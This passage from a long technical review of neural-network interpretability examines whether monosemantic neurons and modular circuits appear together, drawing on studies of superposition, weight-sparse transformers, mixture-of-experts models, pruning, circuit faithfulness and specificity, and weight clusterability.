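The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which probably filter out interference, while the polysemantic neurons had positive ones. The researchers therefore started every bias near −1. At first no neuron responded to anything, so they let the biases shrink slowly towards zero until the neurons began to fire and learn. This produced mostly monosemantic solutions at every learning rate, without increasing the loss.

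Wider networks also had more monosemantic neurons. When there were more neurons than features, the networks that started with negative biases had slightly lower loss than the more mixed ones. With 256 to 512 neurons, their loss was slightly higher, and with 128 or fewer there was no visible difference. Even the most monosemantic networks had about 65 highly mixed neurons. Together, these neurons carried a rough linear copy of the 64-dimensional input, which the network used to adjust its confidence in its answers.

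In these networks, the 64-dimensional input is heavily in superposition, but most features can still have their own neuron in the next layer. Superposition in one part of a network therefore doesn't force neurons elsewhere to have mixed meanings.

### More circuits, or better-separated ones?

Of these mechanisms, computation in superposition comes closest to predicting the strong form of the paradox. The network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained on squared error presumably uses one neuron for each of its 50 features, so its neurons' energy shares should be close to 1. In the network trained on the fourth power of the error, a typical neuron is used for 11 features, so its energy share is about 0.09. Sharing neurons in this way lets the network compute twice as many functions as the first one.

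But those functions are harder to separate, so by the standard of double dissociation, the network with mixed neurons is less modular. In the first network, switching off one neuron should remove one function and leave the other 49 intact. In the second, switching off one feature's five or six neurons would also remove one or two neurons from each of about half the other features, judging by the reported averages. Looking for subspaces instead of neurons would reduce this overlap but not eliminate it, since 100 directions in 50 dimensions can't all be at right angles.

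Whether superposition supports the strong form thus depends on what "better circuits" means. It supports the strong form if "better" means more numerous, and it can support it if "better" means more reliable. In the design from *Circuits in Superposition 2*, giving each circuit neuron more copies protects the circuit against leaks that happen to add up, and also makes every neuron serve more circuits. If "better" means easier to disable one at a time, superposition predicts the opposite.

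The weak form follows more easily. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also built networks by hand in which every feature used five neurons and every neuron served ten features. When the sets of neurons were chosen at random, the loss was 1.67 times that of the trained network. Rearranging the sets to overlap less reduced it to 1.12 times. Every neuron still served ten features, so a score computed one neuron at a time would hardly change, although the circuits interfered with each other much less. Superposition doesn't guarantee that training will make this improvement, but the rearrangement shows how circuits could become better organised while neuron scores stay flat.

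Incidental polysemanticity predicts mixed neurons, but it gives no reason to expect circuits to become more reliable or easier to separate, and the mixing adds no functions to the network. Changing the learning rate or starting bias similarly changes the neuron score without changing the loss. On a version of the task that required absolute values, the more monosemantic networks had lower loss, contrary to the strong form.

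A falling neuron score in a real model could therefore come from useful sharing or from an accident of training. Retraining with other learning rates and starting biases would help distinguish the two. If the score recovers with no loss of performance, the mixing was unnecessary.

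## When do tidier circuits and monosemantic neurons appear together?

Ordinary training does little to penalise neurons with mixed meanings. Any neuron can use every output of the layer below, and all the neurons in a layer can be active on the same input. Several recent methods restrict either which outputs a neuron can use or how many neurons can be active at once. With some of these methods, tidier circuits and more selective neurons seem to appear together, contrary to both forms of the paradox. The evidence is uneven, because no study measured circuits and neurons equally well.

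### Language models with very few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A milder limit on activations left about a quarter of them nonzero.

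The layers of a transformer pass information through a running total, whose coordinates Gao and colleagues call channels. Suppose one neuron writes a concept to this total and five later neurons read it. If the concept has its own channel, this takes six weights. If it lies along a direction that involves 20 channels, each of the six neurons needs 20 weights, for a total of 120. An ordinary network has those weights anyway, but a sparse network has a limited number of nonzero weights and must take the extra ones from other uses. This limit also makes the channels a privileged basis, because rotating them would fill the nearly empty weight matrices with nonzero values.

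To measure circuits, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that still performed well when every other node was frozen at its average. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. At equal loss on the training text, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's.

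Their main measure of size is the number of edges, which favours sparse models. Ten neurons connected to ten channels have 100 edges in a dense network but perhaps a handful in a sparse one, even if both circuits have the same nodes. In a replication, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) counted nodes instead, using models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models still had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

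### Closing a string

The simplest circuit that Gao and colleagues describe has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It handles code in which a string has to close with the same kind of quote that opened it.

In the first layer of neurons, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. At the last token, a later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to attend to the opening quote and the second's to copy its type, which makes the model more likely to predict the matching closing quote.

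The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only 9 of them. The other 32 presumably do something else. Gao and colleagues showed that deleting a circuit's nodes ruins the model's performance on that circuit's task. The unused edges suggest that deleting these nodes could harm other tasks too, so this circuit may not be a module.

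They also checked what the nodes respond to across all the training text, and found that some but not all were exactly monosemantic. One node, which they say they picked for its clarity, is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. They give no average monosemanticity score, but they did find that activity in the channels became more concentrated as the weights became sparser.

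Circuits for harder tasks were less tidy. One circuit determines whether to close a flat list or a nested one by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers inferred that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. It did, even in dense models of similar ability, so they had understood part of how the computation works. But the circuit's six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and tracing it without knowing the task would probably be difficult. In the more complex circuits, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also served other functions, though much less than in dense models.

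A node can behave differently in an extracted circuit than in the full model. Drori found a node that was negative for female names in the extracted circuit but positive for male names in the full model. Another detected questions only after the rest of the network had been removed. A node can therefore look monosemantic because of the extraction. Checking it in the intact model on ordinary text, as Gao and colleagues did for the string circuit, avoids this problem.

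Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a model of fixed size, removing more weights shrinks the circuits but worsens the predictions. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights shrinks the circuits and improves the predictions. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

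*The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a forum post on the same approach, argues that the extra resources are worthwhile because they guarantee that the connections are sparse and that there are no interference weights, which connect unrelated features only because their directions overlap. But this assumes that each neuron and channel represents one feature. If a neuron has two meanings, its outgoing weights still connect both of them to whatever comes next.

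### Can one describe a single weight?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested the weights one at a time. They set a weight to zero, found where in a text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model propose up to 100 rules, each a short piece of code, for when the weight matters. For example, one weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

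To score a rule $f$, they set the weight to zero everywhere except where the rule applies. If $L_0$ is the model's normal loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss with the weight restored only where $f$ applies, then

$$\text{recovery}(f)=\frac{L_\varnothing-L_f}{L_\varnothing-L_0},\qquad \text{score}=\min\bigl(\text{recovery}(f),\;1-\text{recovery}(\text{not }f)\bigr).$$

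A good rule recovers nearly all of the lost performance, and its opposite recovers almost none. A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to at most half of the text. The strictest version of the test also requires the rule to work reliably on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Pass on the original text | Pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 15.0% |
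| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same stories. The sparse model's weights tend to have larger effects, which makes them easier to describe, but the models ranked the same when the weights compared had effects of similar size.

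A larger proportion of the nonzero weights pass in Drori's sparse model than in the dense model, but not a larger number. Only about 2% of the sparse model's weights are nonzero, so those that pass make up roughly 0.2% of all possible weights, compared with 1.5% in the dense model. If these rates hold across both models, the dense one has more weights that can be described, but also far more that nobody can describe.

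Some failures come from limits in the rules rather than from the weights. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when rules could refer only to the current token, because that token alone isn't enough to tell whether a quote opens or closes a string. The weight scored 0.83 when rules could refer back up to eight tokens. Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

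The test doesn't measure whether neurons are monosemantic. A neuron could have one weight for Korean text and another for citations, each perfectly describable, and still have two unrelated meanings. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the input weights of some neurons that seem to have one meaning. A neuron that responds to numbers in Gao and colleagues' model has nine nonzero input weights, including separate ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. These fit together as parts of one meaning. A neuron in Drori's sparse model responds to verbs of speech, such as "whispered" and "announced". Of its 20 strongest input weights, six respond to such verbs, three suppress the neuron for verbs of thought, and seven respond to commas and full stops. Suppressing verbs of thought would help the neuron distinguish verbs of speech from similar verbs, but the punctuation weights fit that meaning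 less well.

### Removing weights after training

Perhaps any network with few connections would have small circuits. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested this by removing 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained vision transformer, then training it further to recover accuracy. As a control, Zhang gave an intact copy the same further training.

The remaining weights did become more modular. Zhang measured how much more cleanly they split into groups than shuffled weights would. This gap rose from 0.27 in the original model to 0.54 with 70% of the weights removed and 1.03 with 90% removed.

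Pruning did not make the circuits tidier. For each of 100 classes, Zhang looked for a set of nodes that could reproduce the model's decisions about that class, and compared circuits that reproduced them equally well. The average circuit contained 15.0% of the nodes in the original model and was 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger in the pruned models. Circuits for different classes also overlapped at least as much as before. The pruned models' circuits contained about three and nine times fewer weights, but only because the whole network had fewer. Neurons in the pruned models were no better at picking out a class than those in the original.

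The limit may have to be present while the network learns, since a network that has already spread its concepts over many neurons can lose most of its weights and keep the same arrangement. But timing isn't the only difference between the two studies. Zhang's sparsest model kept 1 weight in 10, a hundred times the proportion in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, and its tasks were harder. A fair test of timing would prune a trained language model to 1 weight in 1,000 and compare it with one that had the limit from early in training.

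### Experts that process only some of the text

Mixture-of-experts models limit which neurons are active together, because a router sends each token to only a few sub-networks, called experts. Herbst and colleagues compared six of these models with six ordinary ones in the probing tests described earlier. A single expert neuron often detected a concept almost perfectly, while one neuron in an ordinary model did much worse. The difference was smaller when the classifier could use more neurons.

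Model size doesn't explain this. OLMoE, which has about 7 billion weights and uses about 1 billion per token, did better than OLMo-7B, an ordinary model that uses all 7 billion. But the procedure favours experts in other ways.

For each concept, Herbst and colleagues reported the best layer of an ordinary model and the best expert anywhere in a mixture-of-experts model. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, so they could choose from 1,024 experts, compared with 32 layers in OLMo-7B. The experts also contain about three times as many neurons as those layers. Having more candidates makes it more likely that one is a good detector, or that one does well on the test by chance.

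They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. This makes the task easier, because the router has already removed many tokens that the neuron might have confused with the concept. It also leaves fewer tokens for testing. The samples began with 5,000 tokens, so an expert that receives an eighth of them is tested on about 156, because most of its share is used to train the classifier. With so few tokens and so many experts, chance affects the results more.

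The filter can also upset the balance between examples and non-examples. The original samples were half and half, but an expert that specialises in a concept might receive 90% examples. Herbst and colleagues describe no step that restores the balance. A classifier that always answers "yes" has an F1 score of

$$F_1=\frac{2p}{1+p},$$

where $p$ is the proportion of examples. This is 0.67 for a balanced sample and 0.95 when 90% are examples. A neuron that carries no information could therefore appear to be an excellent detector, and choosing the best expert would tend to pick out such cases.

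These effects could also explain part of the finding that models with sparser routing have cleaner neurons. Such models usually have more experts, and each expert receives a smaller share of the tokens. It would help to test the ordinary model's neurons on the same filtered tokens, or to test expert neurons on all tokens and count their activation as zero when the router doesn't select their expert. The second control matches what the neuron contributes in the working model, where its inactivity on other tokens is a real form of selectivity, even if it comes from the router.

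There is better evidence that whole experts have recognisable roles. Herbst and colleagues had a language model describe each expert from the text on which it was most active, and most descriptions were good enough to identify new examples. One expert specialises in closing LaTeX brackets. For 30 experts they also wrote prompts to match the descriptions, and the router consistently sent these to the right expert. When a prompt was written for a different expert, the router left the original expert out 80% of the time. This is weak evidence, because OLMoE uses 8 of 64 experts per token, so random selection would leave out any given expert 87.5% of the time. The researchers estimated how much each expert contributed to the predicted word but did not switch experts off, so whether the experts are modules remains uncertain.

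### Specialisation without a router

Neurons in a plain network can also specialise if the task itself has separate parts. In the clustered-data experiments by Abedsoltan and colleagues described earlier, the clusters were well separated, and the networks had a single layer of 4,096 neurons, with no router and no cluster labels.

Each cluster $c$ has a direction $\mu_c$ that identifies it and a direction $v_c$ that determines the output within it. Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. The researchers measured how far a neuron's incoming weights $w_j$ lie within the plane of these two directions:

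$$S_{j,c}=\frac{\sqrt{(w_j\cdot\mu_c)^2+(w_j\cdot v_c)^2}}{\lVert w_j\rVert}.$$

A neuron counts as specialised if this value is at least 0.9 for some cluster. Neurons with randomly oriented weights almost never reach that level. The table shows this measure alongside the average energy share of the specialised neurons, which is the monosemanticity score described earlier. It also includes a second dataset with 50 clusters, whose directions could overlap.

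| Activation function | Specialised, 25 clusters | Monosemanticity | Specialised, 50 clusters | Monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16% | 0.65 | 22% | 0.97 |
| GELU | 78% | 0.44 | 75% | 0.66 |
| ReGLU | 44% | 0.95 | 75% | 0.99 |
| SwiGLU | 58% | 0.67 | 40% | 0.66 |

Even here, orderly weights and monosemantic neurons do not always appear together. With 25 clusters, ReLU produced a much smaller share of specialised neurons than GELU but a higher monosemanticity score.

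A simple neuron shows how this can happen. In the 25-cluster data, the signal along $\mu_c$ is about 1 in the neuron's own cluster and 0 elsewhere, but the signal $z$ along $v_c$ varies around zero in every cluster. Suppose a ReLU neuron adds $z$ to $m$ times the cluster signal and has a bias of $-m$. It computes $\text{ReLU}(z)$ in its own cluster and $\text{ReLU}(z-m)$ in the others. Its specialisation is perfect for any $m$. If we ignore the small noise in the cluster signal, its monosemanticity is 0.99 for $m=3$ but only 0.22 for $m=1$, because at $m=1$ its weak responses in the 24 other clusters add up.

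The ReLU network's monosemanticity of 0.65 is an average over only the 16% of its active neurons that are specialised. The GELU network's average is lower, but about 36% of its active neurons are specialised and get most of their activity from their own cluster, compared with about 10% in the ReLU network.

Abedsoltan and colleagues grouped inputs by which neurons of a trained ReLU network contributed to the output, then fitted a separate predictor to each group. These predictors did nearly as well as ones fitted to the true clusters, so the network had learned which inputs belong together. The researchers did not test whether removing one cluster's neurons leaves the other clusters unaffected. They also proved that, under simplified conditions, each neuron's weights align with a single cluster early in training, but the proof doesn't cover when neurons fire.

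### Groups that compete for images

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* achieves an effect similar to a router's without adding one. It divides a layer of 512 neurons into groups, usually four. For each image, only the group with the strongest total activity stays on. An extra term in training rewards one group being clearly the most active for each image, and the groups being used evenly overall. This term does not depend on the image's class.

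On ImageNet-100, the mutual information between an image's class and its winning group was 0.649, out of a possible 1.39. Mutual information measures how much knowing one tells you about the other. In an ordinary network, where the "winner" is the most active of four arbitrary groups, it was 0.036. Accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 58.8% for the ordinary network.

The paper gives no monosemanticity scores, but the competition sets a rough minimum. If a neuron responded equally to every image its group wins, its entropy score, the measure used for the topographic networks, would average $0.649/\log 100=0.14$. This assumes groups with sharp boundaries, whereas the groups in this experiment had slightly soft ones. The neuron gets this selectivity from its group and may still respond to dozens of classes.

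To test whether the groups work as modules, the researchers assigned each class to the group that won most often on its images, then switched the groups off one at a time. The table shows the accuracy lost on a group's own classes minus the accuracy lost on the other classes, in percentage points, for one training run of each network. The clustering penalty is the one Golechha and colleagues used to keep weights inside groups.

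| Layer | Ordinary network | Clustering penalty | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 10.6 | 21.9 | 11.0 |
| Third | 6.8 | 13.9 | 18.2 |

In the second layer, competition hardly improved on the ordinary network. Removing even an arbitrary group hurts its own classes more than others, because each class is assigned to the group it activates most. The evidence is stronger in the third layer, where switching off a group lowered performance on its own classes by 27.3 points and on the others by 9.2. The clustering penalty gave the largest difference in the second layer, even though group activity there was almost unrelated to class. However, one group in that layer was responsible for 69 of the 100 classes. Groups that track classes closely are therefore not always the ones whose removal mainly affects their own classes.

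### Which limits make a difference?

| Case | What limits interaction | Evidence of organisation | Evidence about neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformers | Very few connections, from early in training | Circuits about 16 times smaller | Some nodes monosemantic, no average score |
| Mixture-of-experts models | Few experts active per token | Experts have recognisable roles | Better single-neuron detectors, by a test that favours experts |
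| Plain networks on clustered data | Separate rules in the data | Network groups inputs by cluster | 0.44 to 0.99 among specialised neurons |
| Sparse competition | One group active per image | Groups track classes, clearer ablation effect in one layer | No score |
| Pruning after training | 70% or 90% of connections removed | More modular weights, circuits no smaller | No improvement |

The first four cases suggest two ways that limits on a network can make its neurons more selective. Limiting connections makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons. Limiting activity keeps a neuron inactive on inputs routed to other parts of the network, so it is at least somewhat selective even if it responds to every input it receives. Clustered data can also make neurons more selective without limits on the network, if neurons learn to stay inactive on inputs outside their own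 cluster.

Mildly limiting the connections between modules may not be enough to make them specialise. Zhang cites an experiment on small networks with built-in modules, whose modules specialised only when hardly any connections linked them. Zhang also cites an experiment in which image classifiers trained to have clustered weights had smaller circuits, but the clusters were no more specialised by class.

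Topographic training, by contrast, keeps every connection available and lets every neuron respond to every image, so it puts little pressure on a neuron to lose any of its meanings.

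## Do circuit measurements show real modularity?

Most evidence that networks are organised comes from circuits that are small or that strongly influence the output, but neither property makes a circuit a module. For instance, Ranka and colleagues showed that a class's most active units gained influence over that class, but did not show that disabling those units would leave other classes unaffected. Part of the apparent paradox could arise because researchers test neurons more strictly than circuits.

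### Four ways to grade a circuit

Researchers usually grade a circuit by how well the model performs a task with only the circuit working, and how badly it performs with the circuit removed. Let $m$ be a measure of performance, such as how strongly the model prefers the right verb. It is $m(M)$ for the full model, $m(C)$ when everything outside circuit $C$ is ablated, $m(\bar C)$ when only the circuit is ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ when everything is. Then

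$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{m(\bar C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it can do the task alone, and a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it can. (Confusingly, a lower completeness score means a more complete circuit.)

Both scores describe a single task. *Consistency* measures how much the same parts recur across examples of the task. *Specificity* measures how much more performance on the task drops when its own circuit is removed than when another task's circuit is removed.

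Suppose a model has three parts. P turns words into a form the rest of the model can use, Q adds numbers, and R picks verbs. Arithmetic needs P and Q, and grammar needs P and R.

| Removed | Arithmetic accuracy | Grammar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic circuit (P and Q) | 0% | 0% |
| Grammar circuit (P and R) | 0% | 0% |
| Q alone | 0% | 100% |
| R alone | 100% | 0% |

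The arithmetic circuit is perfectly faithful, complete and consistent. It is necessary for arithmetic but not specific to it, because removing it also ruins grammar, and removing the grammar circuit harms arithmetic just as much.

The last two rows show that the opposite mistake is also possible. The model has separate modules for adding and for picking verbs, but removing whole circuits would not reveal them because both circuits include P.

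### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found very small circuits in an ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used four sentence templates, with openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should be followed by "have" rather than "has". For each template, they ranked the model's neurons on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-ranked ones, set the rest to their average values, and tested the resulting circuit on 40 other pairs. About 200 neurons out of nearly 460,000 gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. The figure of 200 counts a neuron twice if it matters at two different words. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

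Neurons looked much worse in earlier circuit studies, largely because those studies measured the outputs of the MLP, the block of a transformer layer that contains the neurons, rather than the neurons' activations. In this model, the MLP first computes 14,336 neuron activations. It then multiplies them by a matrix to get 4,096 outputs, which it adds to the model's running total.

In Arora and colleagues' tests, circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. They suggest that this is because the activations, unlike the outputs, form a privileged basis. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and output weights of 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 adds 1, −1, 1 and −1 to four outputs, so a circuit that needs one node inside the MLP needs four nodes after it. A real neuron can write to thousands of outputs. Arora and colleagues also found that the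 estimated effects of the activations varied more and had more extreme values, so the top few accounted for more of the total.

A better ranking method, relevance patching (RelP), closed the remaining gap with autoencoder features. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in small steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the other, and averages how steeply the output responds. RelP treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers and needs one calculation instead of ten.

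A circuit this small can still contain neurons with mixed meanings. Neuron activations in Llama can be negative as well as positive, and Arora and colleagues used automatic descriptions that cover each sign separately. According to these descriptions, one neuron in a larger version of the agreement circuit responds to chemical production when positive and to French verbs such as "pourrait" and "va" when negative. The French verbs are singular, so that response may be related to agreement, but the chemistry presumably isn't. The neuron can still be part of the circuit because sentences about secretaries and cars don't trigger its response to chemistry.

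Narrow test sentences also make a circuit look more self-sufficient than it is. If the averages come from sentences with the same template, they preserve everything those sentences share, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The 200 neurons then only have to supply whether the subject is singular or plural. The test did not consider removing attention heads, so they presumably kept working. The circuit is also less sparse if we count connections, since exceeding 80% faithfulness took about 100,000 connections among the top 1,000 neurons.

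Arora and colleagues did not test whether removing the agreement circuit harms other abilities. But when they traced how the model answers other kinds of question, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the same 12 neurons appeared in every dataset. They removed these by hand as uninformative. In the example above, these neurons would belong to P.

### Do circuits belong to their tasks?

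*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured consistency and specificity directly in five models with about 2 to 4 billion weights each. It used six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating true-or-false expressions, working out which of two people receives something, finding an object's colour in a passage, answering easy science questions, and answering hard ones.

They used 1,000 examples of each task. An example's circuit $C_i$ is the 10% of the model's parts with the largest estimated effects, and the task's circuit $S$ contains every part that appears in at least half of the example circuits. Consistency is then the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

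$$\text{reuse}=\operatorname{mean}_i\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

For specificity, let $\Delta_A^B$ be the accuracy that task $A$ loses, in percentage points, when task $B$'s circuit is set to zero. The specificity gap is

$$\Delta_A^A-\operatorname{mean}_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B .$$

The researchers ran the analysis once with attention heads and whole MLPs as the parts, and once with single neurons. They also compared two ways of estimating effects, RelP and a version of integrated gradients called EAP-IG.

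| Parts | Method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLPs are consistent but barely specific, while circuits of neurons are specific but seldom recur. Li and Subramani found the same pattern when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

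The lack of specificity at the level of heads and MLPs was partly inevitable, because the circuits included so much of the model. Gemma 2 2B's EAP-IG circuit for addition consists of 24 of the model's 26 MLPs, and Llama-3.2-3B's addition circuit includes all 28 of its MLPs. Removing that much would damage almost any ability. The check on necessity compares the circuit with a random set of the same size and make-up drawn from the rest of the model, but Gemma has only two MLPs left to draw from, which undermines the check. With RelP, Gemma's addition circuit had only about 11 MLPs and the model's average gap rose to 13 points, but the gap stayed near zero in the Llama and Qwen models.

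A better test is to remove only the parts that two tasks don't share, like removing Q or R in the example. Li and Subramani did this with the parts that appear in every example's circuit. The parts exclusive to addition behaved like Q, since removing them eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, removing the exclusive parts harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. At this level, the models had something like a module for addition but no clear module for any of the other five tasks.

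The neuron circuits were closer to being modules, though not clean ones. In Gemma 2 2B, the two science tasks and the colour task lost 55% to 72% of their accuracy without their own neurons, but these three tasks and addition also lost 26% to 31% without another task's neurons. The colour task's circuit has about 6,900 neurons, compared with an average of 1,200 for the other tasks, so we would expect removing it to do more damage. The circuit for hard science questions is better evidence of modularity, because it has only about 170 neurons, compared with an average of 2,600 for the others. That task still lost more accuracy without its own neurons than without another task's.

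### Why few neurons recur

Low reuse doesn't necessarily mean the computation is disorderly. Arora and colleagues found neurons in Llama that track parts of the answer to a sum, such as its last digit. A neuron for answers ending in 7 should matter in about a tenth of sums, so it couldn't appear in half of the example circuits, even if it works reliably.

The task about two people shows the same thing, since removing its shared neurons didn't affect accuracy. Li and Subramani repeated the test in Gemma with autoencoder features, and accuracy stayed at 100% after they removed the 256 shared features. But removing each example's own top features made the right name over 100,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, and that the features that determine the name differ from example to example.

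The cutoff also lowers reuse. The top 10% of neurons in Gemma 2 2B is about 24,000 per example, and many of them probably contribute little and vary by chance. Based on the circuit sizes, reuse for addition was at most 4% with this cutoff but at least 7% with a 1% cutoff.

A more serious problem is that the two methods often find different circuits for the same task. Their scores for heads and MLPs had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Their circuits shared 23% of the heads and MLPs that appeared in either circuit, and 16% of the neurons. By the same measure, EAP-IG circuits for two *different* tasks shared 56% of their heads and MLPs. So for heads and MLPs, changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

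Consistency also fell as the language model OLMo-2-1B trained. Li and Subramani counted the heads and MLPs that appear in at least 95% of a task's example circuits. These made up 44% to 67% of the average example circuit during the first 32 billion tokens of training. Most of the drop came between 76 and 399 billion tokens, and for most of the remaining training the share was between 0% and 26%, depending on the task.

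This doesn't show that the model became less organised. For most of training, accuracy on addition, the science questions and the colour task was near chance, so the early circuits can't have been for doing those tasks well. They may have been only the parts that affected any output. The agreement circuits described earlier, which were in other models and measured differently, became smaller during training. Anyone claiming that organisation rises during training therefore has to say which kind of organisation they mean.

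### Clusters in the weights

Earlier researchers had looked for modules without choosing a task first. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph in which neurons are the nodes and the absolute sizes of the weights are the strengths of the connections. An algorithm divided the neurons into 12 clusters, and they scored the division by its normalised cut:

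$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{i=1}^{12}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\operatorname{vol}(X_i)} .$$

Here $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the connections that leave cluster $X_i$, and $\operatorname{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum, over each neuron in the cluster, of the strengths of all its connections. The score is 0 if no connections leave any cluster, and it can't exceed 12. Before training, one set of small networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4, so about 86% of the average cluster's connection strength led outside it.

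Trained networks usually had lower scores. But a few large weights can produce clusters by chance, so Filan and colleagues also compared each network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Six large image classifiers were each more clusterable than 99 of their 100 shuffled copies. Some smaller convolutional networks were also more clusterable than their shuffled copies, but many were not.

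Clusterability showed some sign of a link with function. Networks that had to add two digits shown side by side could process each half of the image separately, and they were more clusterable, relative to shuffled copies, than networks whose two digits always belonged to the same class. Still, the score depends only on the weights, so "clusterability" is a more accurate word for it than "modular", which appeared in the title of the study's first version, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020).

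Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested what the clusters do in a follow-up, *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They disabled each cluster's neurons one layer at a time and compared the damage with that from disabling 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. More clusters than expected by chance were unusually important, but the average cluster did not always matter more than a random group. Neurons in a cluster also tended to respond to shared features of the input, though not to the same classes.

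Even connections that a designer has deliberately limited are a poor guide to function. In Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, two modules of 25 neurons each saw one handwritten digit, and in principle they needed to exchange only one bit, namely whether their digit was odd or even. If a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between the modules exists, a standard measure of structural modularity is

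$$Q=\frac{1-p}{2(1+p)},$$

which is at most 0.5. Even above $Q=0.4$, where fewer than about 11% of the possible connections exist, the modules specialised only weakly. Three different measures of specialisation, including ablation, rose sharply only when almost no connections were left.

### Masks that isolate a function

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) chose a function first and then looked for the weights it needs. They froze a trained network, gave each weight a probability of being kept, and trained these probabilities so that the network could still do one chosen task with as few weights as possible. The result is a mask, a list of which weights to keep. They worked with weights because two functions can pass through the same neuron using different weights, and clustering neurons would miss that separation.

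In one experiment, a network received four numbers and had to output two separate sums. The table shows its accuracy on each sum. Guessing would be right 1% of the time. An LSTM is a type of recurrent network.

| Weights kept | Feedforward: sum 1 | Feedforward: sum 2 | LSTM: sum 1 | LSTM: sum 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask for sum 1 | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| All except that mask | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
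| Mask for sum 2 | 1% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| All except that mask | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

The second and fourth rows together show a double dissociation. They matter more than the rows for the masks, because training a mask might assemble a working subnetwork that the full network never relied on. The LSTM would score about 0.97 on the index that Saha and colleagues use. But each sum had its own inputs and outputs, so removing just one sum's input weights would break it and spare the other. The stronger evidence is that the two masks also shared few weights in the middle of the network, where sharing was possible.

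Csordás and colleagues saw it as a failure that the networks had learned addition twice, since an engineer would build one adder and reuse it. Their networks generally developed specialised parts but did not reuse them. Image classifiers, for example, had weights that mattered almost exclusively for one class.

The two senses of modularity can therefore conflict. A reusable part that serves many tasks will fail a test of specificity, because removing it harms all of them. Li and Subramani raise this possibility for their own results. One attention head shared by all six task circuits in Llama-3.2-3B attends to the digits in sums and to the names in sentences about two people. It might be a general-purpose module for finding the relevant words. To show this, researchers would have to identify the operation the tasks share and demonstrate that the head performs it. The head's presence in all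 six circuits is not enough evidence, because a head that only supports the model's general functioning would also appear in every circuit.

### Groups of neurons that act together

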